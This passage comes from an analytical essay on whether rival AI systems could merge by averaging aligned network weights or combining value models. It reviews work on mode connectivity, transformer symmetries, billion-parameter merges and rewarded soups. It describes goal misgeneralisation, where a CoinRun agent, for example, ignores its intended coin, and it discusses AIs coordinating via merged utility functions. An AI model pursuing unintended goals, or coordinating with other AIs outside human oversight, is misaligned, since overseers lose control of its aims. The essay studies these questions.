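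In practice, the reorderings found for separate pairs of networks may be inconsistent with each other. Crisostomi explains in a blog post that aligning network A with B, B with C, and C with A can leave the neurons far from their original positions. Aligning every network with one reference network avoids this, but the choice of reference is arbitrary and can change the results by double digits. The merging method in Crisostomi's thesis instead aligns all the networks with a shared space that belongs to none of them.

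With two parties, the choice of reference doesn't matter, because reordering A to match B gives the same merged network as reordering B to match A, apart from the order of its neurons. Three or more rivals would also have to bargain over which network to use as the reference.

### Variance collapse

Even well-matched neurons are rarely identical, and averaging them weakens their signals. Suppose two matched neurons each have a signal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The standard deviation of their average is

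√(½ × (1 + 0.5)) ≈ 0.87.

The signals from the two parent neurons partly cancel, so the merged neuron's output varies less than either parent's. The next layer weakens the signal further. If each of 20 layers reduced the variation by about 13%, only about 6% of it would be left.

This is variance collapse. *REPAIR* (2022), by Jordan and colleagues, corrects it with a fairly simple method, rescaling each neuron in the merged network so that the mean and spread of its signal match the average of its parents' values. Measuring those values takes only a few passes over the training data, according to *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023). For a standard ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the repair cut the barrier after reordering from 16% to 1.5%.

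The repaired network no longer lies on the straight line between its parents, and *REPAIR* acknowledges that this makes it weaker support for the conjecture. This doesn't matter if the goal is only a working merged network. The result also helps explain why the CIFAR-10 merge in *Git Re-Basin* worked so well. Those ResNets used LayerNorm, which resets the scale of the signals for every input and so automatically undoes some of the shrinkage. The more common BatchNorm relies on statistics stored during training, which are wrong for the merged network until someone recalculates them.

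### Why transformers need more than reordering

Today's language models are transformers, which have symmetries that simpler networks lack. For each piece of text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in.

The list has no natural coordinates. If it held only two numbers, A might store some feature as (1, 0) while B stores it as (0.71, 0.71). Swapping B's two numbers changes nothing, so reordering can't align B's feature with A's, but rotating B's coordinates by 45 degrees can. B will behave exactly as before if the engineer also rotates the weights that every layer uses to read from and write to the stream. The layers normalise the stream before reading it, but dividing a list by its overall size gives the same result whether it happens before or after the rotation, and the engineer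 can fold the other parts of normalisation into neighbouring weights.

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, adds further symmetries. Each layer has several attention heads and adds their outputs together, so their order doesn't matter. Each head computes how much one position should draw on another by multiplying a list of numbers called the query by another called the key. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the products the same. More generally, a change to the keys can cancel any reversible linear change to the queries. The same goes for the head's value weights, which pick out what information to move, and its output weights, which write it to the stream. Each layer also has a block of ordinary neurons that can be reordered like the ones in the |x| example.

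Some designs don't allow all of these changes. For instance, many recent language models mark positions by rotating the queries and keys, which rules out some changes to the queries and keys that would otherwise be possible.

### Learned matching

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used these symmetries to align separately trained transformers. They first used weight matching, extended to cover rotations and attention heads, and then trained the alignment itself. Each training step blends A with the transformed B, with A making up 40 to 60 percent of the blend, measures the blend's loss on a batch of training data, and adjusts the transformation to lower that loss. Neither original network's behaviour changes, because training can only choose among equivalent versions of B.

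The researchers tested this on small image transformers and on two small, six-layer language models in the style of GPT-2. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Method | Images (CIFAR-10) | Images (CIFAR-100) | Text (BookCorpus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching neurons by their activity | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering the stream only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
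| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the method may rotate the residual stream or just reorder its coordinates. Reordering left a clear barrier in every case, so the improvement came from allowing rotation. Theus and colleagues found that weight matching had already put the neurons and heads in essentially the right order, and that the training mainly made small corrections to the rotation.

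Learned matching took far less computation than training the networks. The image models trained for 150 passes over their data, and the matching took 5. But unlike weight matching, learned matching needs training data and a loss to minimise.

These results fit the wider literature. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), linear connectivity typically fails on the raw weights but often emerges once one accounts for symmetries. However, six-layer networks are tiny by current standards, and it wasn't obvious that the method would work on larger ones.

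### Merging billion-weight language models

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended merging to much larger models. They used pairs of publicly available models with identical architectures, mostly from Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in many sizes.

Li and Shen's method, dual learned matching, transforms both networks instead of holding one fixed. This doesn't make any new merged networks possible, because they prove that any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single transformation of one network, followed by a harmless change of coordinates for the blend. But it does make good alignments easier to find in training, perhaps because both networks can move towards a smoother part of the loss landscape. They also blended the networks in every proportion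 during training, not just near the midpoint, and allowed changes within each attention head. They kept the order of neurons and heads from weight matching.

The table gives the barriers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It lists the Pythia models by their number of weights. HF-1.8B is a pair from Hugging Face.

| Pair | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
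|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| HF-1.8B | 7.50 | – | – | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

A barrier is easier to interpret as a change in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 18 is about as uncertain as if it were picking the next word-piece from 18 equally likely options. The two 1B models each had a perplexity of about 18. Their plain average was useless, with a perplexity of about 1,760, but the midpoint after dual learned matching had a perplexity of 22.

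Weight matching barely helped here, and for two of the four pairs it raised the barrier. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the alignment on data. Size doesn't fully explain the barriers, since OLMo-7B has about as many weights as the largest Pythia model but a far higher barrier. At the worst point on the line between the two OLMo networks, perplexity was 51.8, compared with about 11 at the ends. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initial weights and the course of training may all matter, but they didn't test which was responsible.

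### How different were the paired models?

The models in each Pythia pair were very similar. One was trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and the other on the same collection with the duplicates removed. They also shared an architecture, a tokeniser and an objective. Li and Shen call their models independently trained, but they don't report whether the two models in a pair started from different random weights. Either way, the huge raw barriers show that plain averaging fails on these pairs, but this doesn't establish that the method would work as well on two models with less in common.

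HF-1.8B is a better test of that because one of its models learned from the Pile and the other from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Matching cut the barrier from 7.50 to 0.55, so the worst blend had a perplexity of about 27, compared with about 15 for each parent. This is a striking result given the different training data, but the damage is clearly larger than for the bigger Pythia pairs.

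The choice of test text may also make the method look better than it is. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText's training set and measured the barrier on its test set. After alignment, a blend of 90% of one Pythia 6.9B model and 10% of the other had a perplexity of about 9.7, well below the 13 or so of the two original models. Alignment changes the behaviour of the blends but not of the original models, so the training was probably adapting the blends to Wikipedia articles as well as lining up the networks. The blends may do worse on other kinds of text, even if the barrier on Wikipedia articles is low.

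A small test on other tasks suggests that it does. Li and Shen gave the Pythia 1B models three sets of multiple-choice questions, one about everyday physical situations and two about science. Random guessing would score about 50% on the first set and about 25% on the other two.

| Model | PIQA (physical situations) | SciQ (science) | ARC-Easy (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.95% | 83.90% | 56.73% |
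| Plain average | 54.35% | 35.50% | 29.08% |
| Learned matching | 55.98% | 64.80% | 36.57% |
| Dual learned matching | 56.42% | 64.40% | 37.16% |

The merged model kept about two thirds of the original's advantage over guessing on SciQ, but only about a third on the other two tests. Li and Shen describe this as a limitation of their current setup. Their matching used hundreds of millions of word-pieces of text, while each Pythia model had trained on about 300 billion, and using more text might preserve more. That seems plausible, but if the parties have to keep training the merged model until its abilities return, they are moving towards training a successor.

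Merging also damages the image models, even when the barrier is lower. Li and Shen report that every blend of their largest pair stays above 69% accuracy on ImageNet. The parents scored about 86% and 83%, so the worst blend was more than 13 points below the weaker parent.

None of these experiments measured goals. The language models had learned to predict text, and nobody had trained the two models in a pair to pursue different goals. The method also needs a loss that both parties accept. That's easy for Wikipedia articles, since both models were trained to predict the next word. Two agents with rival goals have no such shared loss, and whoever chose the training examples would influence the resulting blend. Ainsworth and colleagues raised a related worry about merging in general, asking whether someone could "gerrymander" part of a dataset by splitting it across many models.

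### Different widths, designs and tokenisers

Rival developers are unlikely to have built identical networks. Differences in width are the easiest to handle. Theus and colleagues aligned image transformers whose residual streams held 256 and 512 numbers. A wider stream has room for everything in a narrower one, so one can rewrite the smaller network to use a 256-dimensional subspace of the larger stream without changing the network's behaviour.

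But the loss rose noticeably near the smaller network, and the researchers found a path without added loss only by keeping the mixture closer to the larger one. In a negotiation, the owner of the smaller network might bargain for most of the mixture, then learn that the blends that work are all closer to the other party's network.

Differences in depth are harder to handle. If each layer adds its result to a running stream, one can pad the shorter network with layers that add nothing, but someone then has to decide which of B's layers match which of A's. If the networks do the same work at different depths, the average combines unrelated steps, as it does for the two hand-built networks that check the halves of a square in opposite orders.

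Differing tokenisers cause another problem. A tokeniser splits text into pieces, and the network has a row of weights for each piece in its vocabulary. If row 500 stands for "cat" in A and "tax" in B, averaging the rows is meaningless. An engineer can reorder the rows to match the pieces both networks share, much as one reorders neurons. But some pieces will exist in only one vocabulary, and a word that is one piece for A may be three for B. The networks then process the same sentence as sequences of different lengths, which reordering rows can't fix. Li and Shen limit their method to models with compatible architectures, dimensions and tokenisers, and say that extending it to different architectures or substantially different objectives remains challenging.

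Some merging methods are meant to handle different architectures. AdaMMS, a 2025 method for models that process both images and text, matches the parts that two designs have in common and interpolates between them. It chooses the proportions without labelled examples, based on how consistent the resulting models' answers are. However, the models in its main experiments contain language models from the same family, so their shared parts already have a common origin. This makes the method useful for combining different extensions of one lineage, but it isn't evidence that two unrelated lineages can be merged.

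When the weights of two networks don't correspond in a useful way, the parties can still train a third network to imitate both. This method, called distillation, needs only the networks' outputs.

### Moving a task vector to another base model

The parties might not need to merge two whole networks if most of what B's owner cares about is in B's task vector, the weight changes made by fine-tuning. If an engineer could transfer that vector to A's base model, both parties' changes would apply to the same base, so the parties could try the ordinary methods for merging within a lineage.

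In the |x| example, suppose a team fine-tunes network A to respond more strongly to positive inputs, which changes its input weights from (1, −1) to (1.5, −1). The task vector is (0.5, 0). The team wants to add it to network B, which has its neurons in the opposite order, with input weights of (−1, 1). Adding the vector directly gives (−0.5, 1), which weakens B's response to negative inputs and leaves its response to positive ones unchanged. If the team first reorders the vector to (0, 0.5), B's weights become (−1, 1.5), and it responds more strongly to positive inputs as intended.

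The same works for any symmetry that acts linearly on the weights, such as reordering neurons or rotating the residual stream. If S is the transformation that aligns one base model with the other, then

S(base + task vector) = S(base) + S(task vector).

The transfer would be exact if the two base models were the same network in different coordinates. Separately trained base models are only roughly alike, so the transformed vector changes features that may differ slightly or substantially from those it changed in the original model.

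Rinaldi and colleagues proposed this kind of transfer in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025). When a developer releases a new base model, everyone who fine-tuned the old one would normally have to fine-tune the new one too. The researchers wanted to carry the old changes over without using training data. Their method reorders the attention heads and then the units inside them, so that the old task vector fits the new model. A later method from some of the same researchers uses a handful of labelled examples to find which direction each weight should move in the new model, and drops the parts of the old vector that point the other way.

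This filter makes sense for a skill, since the labelled examples show what good performance is. For a goal, the parties would need examples of the choices that serve B's goal, including cases where it conflicts with A's. Anything missing from those examples could be lost in the transfer. And if what B consistently favours depends on features that B's base model learned, the task vector may not contain enough of the goal to transfer it.

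## Is there a goal inside a trained network that could be carried over?

A goal would be easiest to carry from one network to another if it were in a single part that an engineer could cut out. Commenters on Dai's 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, briefly discussed whether trained networks are likely to have such a part.

A commenter doubted that advanced AIs would have explicit utility functions, and said that even an AI that behaves as if it maximises one might hold it somewhere inside a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down. Dai answered that two AIs could merge without writing their utility functions down, by isolating the parts of their networks that encode them and optimising a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He added that the AIs would probably have to look inside the networks somehow to set the weights in that average,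 because they couldn't learn enough by treating the networks as black boxes.

A goal may be too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate. Dai doubted that this would matter for long, because some other AIs, nearly as intelligent, would have cleanly separable utility functions and would outcompete the entangled ones by merging.

Suppose network A calculates how many paperclips each plan would produce and picks the plan with the highest number. An engineer could in principle copy that calculation into another agent. Network B has only habits, such as bending any wire it comes across. The two may behave identically in a wire factory, but B doesn't score outcomes, so it has no score to average with A's. Even A's calculation may be hard to move. If it reads the number of paperclips from neuron 812, it's useless without the layers that make neuron 812 count paperclips. Copying the calculation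 also preserves A's goal only if that calculation drives A's choices, including in situations A has never encountered.

### What CoinRun agents learned

It would be unsafe for the parties to skip all this by using the rewards that their developers trained the AIs on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows why. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

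This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than the goal its developers intended. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward couldn't determine which one the agent would learn.

In another game, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. A party that believed its goal was to open chests would therefore bring to a merger a goal closer to collecting keys.

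More varied training helps a lot. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to follow it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the intended goal by continuing to train on levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information from those levels. But developers can only vary the features they think of, and a rival would have to know the training in detail to judge whether they had varied enough.

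One can also try to infer a goal from behaviour alone. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed rule for what to do in each position. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

p(path) = sum over rewards R of p(path | R) × p(R),

where p(R) is how plausible the reward was beforehand. In a small grid world, they tested one agent that walked reliably to where the goal used to be and another that got stuck when it started from a new position. The method gave the first a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed and the second about 0.07. It can also estimate which reward the agent is pursuing, and it doesn't require the goal to occupy any particular part of the network. However, it needs a sensible list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in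 large, complex environments.

### A scoring part that doesn't match the behaviour

The CoinRun agent is a good test of Dai's proposal because it has a part that scores situations. Its training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates help train the actor.

Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's scores on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The scores were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. The critic's score peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or turned back. But the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there.

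The reward was for the coin, the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the actor moved right. If two parties had isolated the critic and built a new agent to maximise its output, that agent would have pursued a goal that neither the developers nor the original agent had.

This mismatch is possible because the critic doesn't choose moves after training. An agent that chose its moves by searching for the highest-scoring plan would follow the scores much more closely. But it would still have the critic's mistake about coins, and a more thorough search would only lead it to the wall more reliably.

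### Eleven maps of the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the goals inside a network with 3.5 million weights. Langosco's group had trained the network to find cheese in a maze, always placing it somewhere in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

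The choice was partly predictable from three distances measured in the maze. Using them, the researchers predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the fork where the two routes separated, which helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps. That would be odd if the agent were weighing one destination against the other, because walls can make the walk long even when the cheese is close. It seems more likely that the agent has two goals and nearby cheese triggers one of them.

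About halfway through, the network holds 128 grids of numbers, each a rough map of the maze. The researchers found 11 that mark where the cheese is. They replaced these with the corresponding grids from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11%. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers in the grids was often enough to send the agent to the matching part of the maze.

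This control was impressive for a network that nobody designed to be steered this way, but it was only partial. The researchers measured how readily the agent headed straight for a chosen square, on a scale from 0 to 1. Editing one grid gave an average of 0.647 on small mazes, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other cheese-seeking machinery that the researchers hadn't found. Transplanting only the 11 grids would therefore leave out part of the goal.

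The grids also record where the cheese is, which is different from how much the agent favours reaching it. To change that preference, the researchers subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's internal numbers with and without cheese in the maze. The agent became less likely to go for the cheese, but often it behaved as if it couldn't detect the cheese at all. Adding the vector did nothing. Adding a similar vector for the corner strengthened the corner's pull, but subtracting it didn't weaken that pull. Merging values requires a way to set each goal's share, and each of these vectors could change a goal's influence in only one direction.

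However, subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects, and the researchers were surprised that the two didn't interfere. Apparently, a network's goals can be adjusted even when they can't be removed.

### Do language models have utility functions?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the answers as well as possible with the formula

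probability of choosing x over y = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²)].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into a probability of 50% and larger gaps into probabilities closer to 100%. If both spreads are 1, a gap of 1 means the model chooses x about 76% of the time.

The fit improved steadily with model size. The largest models almost never gave circular answers, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the prizes, as expected-utility theory requires. This is decent evidence that their stated preferences have a consistent order, which makes a joint utility function at least conceivable for them.

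Stated preferences may not drive behaviour, though. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. Many choices remain unexplained, and naming a painting is still only answering a question. The method also hides some inconsistency, because the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that always picks the first option therefore counts as indifferent.

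A model's apparent values can also depend on how they are elicited. The utilities fitted to the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the researchers note that it may deny any such preference if asked directly. Two parties to a merger would have to decide whether the goal they had agreed to preserve was the fitted one or the stated one.

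The researchers also trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, to predict the fitted utilities. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities themselves, so these models contain the information in a form that is easy to read. But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses to make decisions, just as the critic's score didn't determine where the CoinRun agent went.

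A probe also computes its score from numbers that all the earlier layers help to produce, so moving the score to another agent means moving those layers too. Dai's proposal could probably still work. The parties could keep most of both networks to compute scores and train a new agent on the combined scores. This would take more computing power but wouldn't require cutting a goal out of either network.

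They would still have to put the scores on a common scale. The formula measures the strength of a preference by how consistently the model chooses. Suppose all spreads are 1, model A picks x over y 76% of the time, and model B picks y over x 98% of the time. A's gap is then 1 and B's is about 2.9, so a sum with equal shares ranks y above x. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively, so this scale could give the bigger model more weight even if its preferences aren't stronger in any useful sense.

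The researchers found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they think overlapping training data is a likely cause. This suggests that rivals might sometimes have fewer differences to settle than they expect. But the finding concerns general preferences between outcomes, and it might not hold for the particular goals that two competing developers train into their systems.

### Reading a goal from what fine-tuning changed

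There is a way to extract a score from some fine-tuned models without finding the part that contains it. Developers who fine-tune a language model with a reward usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If δ is the strength of the penalty and training finds the best possible trade-off, the value of a response y to a prompt x satisfies

δ × log[p_tuned(y | x) ÷ p_start(y | x)] = V(x, y) − V(x).

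V(x, y) is the value of the finished response y, and V(x) is a baseline for the prompt x. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a score obtained this way an implicit value model. If δ is 0.1 and fine-tuning has doubled the probability of a response, the response's value is 0.1 × log 2 ≈ 0.07 above the baseline. If fine-tuning has halved the probability, the value is about 0.07 below the baseline.

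This answers part of the objection to Dai, because the formula gives a score even if the goal is thoroughly entangled with the rest of the network. The score also reflects what the model learned to do, which could differ from what the reward was meant to encourage. But it captures only the changes made by fine-tuning, so any preference the starting model already had cancels out. The baseline also varies from prompt to prompt, so the score can rank two responses to the same prompt but can't show whether the model favours one situation over another. Finally, real training only approximates the ideal result that the formula assumes.

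### When the goal has its own network

The most favourable case for Dai is a system that keeps the goal separate by design. Xie and colleagues also trained explicit value models, whose only job is to score text. For each possible next word-piece, the value model predicts the reward that the finished response will receive. A separate base model does the writing, and the system chooses the word-piece y with the highest

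p_base(y) × exp[γ × V(y)],

where γ sets how strongly the scores steer the writing. To serve two goals, one can replace V with s × V_A + (1 − s) × V_B, which is the weighted average that Dai described.

Running several value models takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried averaging the models' weights. The value models all came from the same checkpoint of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The researchers tested three pairs of objectives: helpful and harmless answers, helpful and humorous answers, and summaries that were faithful and that readers would prefer.

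Merging the weights worked about as well as averaging the scores. For helpful and harmless answers, it lowered the hypervolume, which measures the range and quality of the trade-offs a method can reach, by only 1.9%. The average of two value models generally earned at least as much of each reward as a straight line between the two models' results would predict, though a few of the summary results fell slightly below it. This suggests that rivals whose goals are already in value models from one lineage could merge those models with little compute. Rivals from different lineages could still average the scores if their value models use the same vocabulary of word-pieces.

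The merged value models also responded more reliably than averaged scores when the researchers changed the requested mix. The researchers compared pairs of requests and counted how often every reward moved in the right direction, and their full system often got a perfect score. But this measure ignores the size of the move, so a system that went from 50–50 to 51–49 when asked for 90–10 would still score perfectly. The test also used the same reward models that the value models had learned to predict. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead, the results no longer followed the requested order perfectly. Two parties who need to know their shares within a few points would want much stronger evidence.

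The base model also influences the outcome. Taking the logarithm of the selection rule gives

log p_base(y) + γ × s × V_A(y) + γ × (1 − s) × V_B(y),

which makes the base model look like a third party to the bargain. Suppose it gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%. A scores them 1 and 0, B scores them 0 and 2, and s is ½. The average scores are 0.5 and 1, so the compromise favours the second word. With γ = 1 the system does choose it, since 0.4 × e^1 ≈ 1.09 beats 0.6 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.99. With γ = 0.1 it chooses the first, because the base model's preference outweighs both parties' scores.

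Raising γ doesn't fully solve this. Xie and colleagues found that value models could steer a fixed base model only within a narrow range, whatever the strength. If the base model rarely generates anything that serves a goal, the value model can only select among poor options. Their full system therefore builds a new base model for every requested mix by averaging the weights of models trained on different combinations of the rewards. Adding value models improved the hypervolume by 4.4% for helpful and harmless answers and by 15.8% for helpful and humorous ones. A good deal of what served each objective therefore seems to have been in the network that wrote the answers, even though the system was designed around separate value models.

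Helpfulness and humour are also fairly mild goals to combine, and the scores were rough. The reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness picked the preferred answer in only about 73% of test comparisons. That may be good enough for choosing among ordinary sentences, but a powerful agent searching for the highest-scoring plan would be more likely to find cases where the score is badly wrong.

### Would AIs with separable goals win?

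If separable goals are useful enough, competition might produce AIs that have them even if today's networks don't. Keeping goals separate needn't reduce ability much. Xie and colleagues' best versions with separate value models had a hypervolume 15.3% higher than the best competing method on helpful and harmless answers, and 28.3% higher on helpful and humorous ones. This somewhat supports Dai, although steering text is much easier than running an agent that plans for years. The extra networks also take more memory and computation.

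An AI gains from being able to merge only if others can merge with it. Suppose a merger would increase its resources by 10%, while keeping its goal separable uses up 3% of them. If a fraction q of its rivals have separable goals, its average gain from merging is 10% × q, so separability is worthwhile only when q is above 30%. The first AI with a separable goal would lose the 3% and have nobody to merge with. Enough AIs might still have separable goals if developers wanted them for another reason, such as making their systems easier to inspect. But if AIs can get most of the same benefit from enforceable contracts, merging adds less and the threshold is higher.

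Another commenter questioned whether cooperation is an advantage, since in evolution an organism can often do best by taking the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with a mechanism to ensure it is mutual. That's a fair answer, but a merger needs more than a way to detect cheating. Each party would have to check that the other's scoring part determined its choices, and the CoinRun critic would have failed that check even though nobody was cheating. Competition would therefore have to favour AIs whose goals outsiders can verify, a harder requirement to meet than separability.

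## Does averaging two networks trained on different rewards give a weighted compromise?

If averaging two networks' weights also blended their goals, two parties could merge their networks without locating the goal inside either one. Each party would fine-tune its own copy of a base model on its own reward, and an engineer would average the copies' weights. Researchers have tried this since 2023, mostly so that one model can suit people with different preferences.

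### Rewarded soups

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments closest to value merging. The main tests started with a version of the language model LLaMA-7B already trained to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on each reward, changing nothing else between runs, and averaged the copies in many proportions. They compared these averages with joint training, in which one network learns from a weighted sum of the rewards.

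Joint training matches Dai's joint utility function more closely, but it takes a new run for every choice of shares. Averaging takes one run per reward, after which an engineer can make any blend with almost no extra computation.

Rewarded soups depend on two working hypotheses. One extends linear mode connectivity from a single loss to several rewards. If A and B are the two copies' weights, a is A's proportion in the average, and R is either party's reward, it requires

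R(a × A + (1 − a) × B) ≥ a × R(A) + (1 − a) × R(B).

Under the connectivity hypothesis, an equal average of the two copies must earn at least the mean of what they earn, on both A's reward and B's. The other, much stronger hypothesis is that the averages cover the whole Pareto front, so that averaging can reach every efficient trade-off that the same kind of training could. Suppose each copy earns 10 on its own reward and 2 on the other party's. An equal average that earns 6 on both satisfies the connectivity hypothesis, but it isn't on the Pareto front if joint training would earn 9 on both.

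In the summarising tests, one reward favoured complete summaries and the other favoured faithful ones. The averaged networks earned more reward than the connectivity hypothesis required and came close to the results of joint training. Rame and colleagues compared averaging with joint training by hypervolume, here the area between a method's results and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging was about 8% worse on Reuters news stories (0.367 against 0.340 for joint training) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

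One news story was about mobs in Malawi hunting supposed vampires. The copy trained for completeness wrote that the mobs had been killing suspected vampires, and that the UN and the US embassy had declared no-go zones. The copy trained for faithfulness wrote only that vigilante violence had caused widespread panic and death, which leaves less to get wrong. The blends mostly fell between these in detail, but blends with 50% to 80% of the faithful copy wrote that the mobs had arrested suspected vampires, which neither original had written. One story is weak evidence, and the researchers found no general drop in the quality of the blends' text.

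The method also worked outside language. In an image-captioning test, one reward measured how much of the generated caption matched captions written by people, and the other measured how much of those captions it covered. Averaging and joint training had the same hypervolume, 0.140, and setting a to the desired share was close to optimal. In a test with a simulated humanoid, one reward was for speed alone and the other also penalised forceful movements. In that test, joint training with equal shares did slightly better than averaging.

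Like other merges of fine-tuned models, rewarded soups require a shared base model. With one, the method still worked when Rame and colleagues doubled the length of fine-tuning on two tasks.

### Equal proportions can give unequal influence

It would be convenient if averaging two networks 50–50 gave their owners equal influence. A simple case shows why it needn't. Suppose each party's reward peaks at its own network's weights and falls with the squared distance from them:

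R_A(w) = −k_A × (distance from w to A)²

R_B(w) = −k_B × (distance from w to B)².

Here k_A and k_B measure how steeply each reward falls. Most smooth functions look roughly like this close to a peak, so it is a reasonable approximation if fine-tuning hasn't moved the networks far. If A's agreed share is s, the parties want the weights w that maximise s × R_A + (1 − s) × R_B. At that point the pulls towards A and B cancel:

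s × k_A × (w − A) + (1 − s) × k_B × (w − B) = 0.

Solving for w gives a × A + (1 − a) × B, where

a = s × k_A ÷ [s × k_A + (1 − s) × k_B].

This is partly good news for merging, because some weighted average of the two networks gives the best compromise. But *a* equals *s* only when the two rewards are equally steep, or when one party gets everything.

Suppose k_A is 4 and k_B is 1. For equal shares, the formula gives a = 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8, so A's network should get 80% of the weight in the average. An equal average is the best compromise only if A's share is s = 0.2, since 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5. A's owner could therefore agree to an equal average and get the network that would be best if A's reward counted for only a fifth of the total. If the networks are a distance of 1 apart, the midpoint lowers A's reward by 4 × 0.25 = 1 and B's by only 0.25.

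The parties could look for the right proportion by testing many blends, as Rame and colleagues recommend when the desired trade-off is known. This is easy for one developer with two rewards. Rivals would each need honest scores from the other, and either could get a more favourable blend by exaggerating how steeply its own reward falls as the blend shifts toward the other network.

### The units of a reward

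Steepness depends on units, just as a weighted sum of utilities does. Suppose both parties start with a steepness of 1 and A's owner then multiplies every reward by 4. The midpoint between the networks doesn't move, but it was the best compromise for s = 0.5 and is now the best one for s = 0.2. Whether an equal average is fair therefore depends on the units chosen for each party's rewards.

Parties could try to agree on a common scale. In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation before comparing rewards for different values. This makes the numbers comparable, but the result depends on which answers are in the dataset. Adding a few answers that one party hates would increase the spread of its rewards, so all its other preferences would look weaker after the rescaling.

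Units can also change the network that training produces, because a reward with bigger numbers can overcome more of the usual penalty for moving away from the base model. Consider a network with one weight, w, which makes a paperclip with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w))

and otherwise makes a thumbtack. The base model has w = 0, so it makes equal numbers of each. A's owner gives 5 points for a paperclip, B's owner gives 5 points for a thumbtack, and both use the penalty with a strength of 1. The best weights are then 5 for A and −5 for B. Each network makes its owner's preferred object 99.3% of the time, and their average, 0, makes equal numbers.

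Now suppose A's owner gives 15 points for a paperclip. A's weight becomes 15, which barely changes its behaviour because A already made paperclips almost every time. But the average weight is now (15 − 5) ÷ 2 = 5, so the merged network makes paperclips 99.3% of the time. B's owner could test A's network thoroughly before the merger and hardly notice the difference, even though the merged network would almost never do what B's owner wants.

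In this example, joint training on the average of the two rewards gives the same weight as averaging the networks, 5, and it has the same problem with units. With joint training, though, the parties have to write both rewards into one formula, where a 15 next to a 5 is easy to spot.

### When no average is the best compromise

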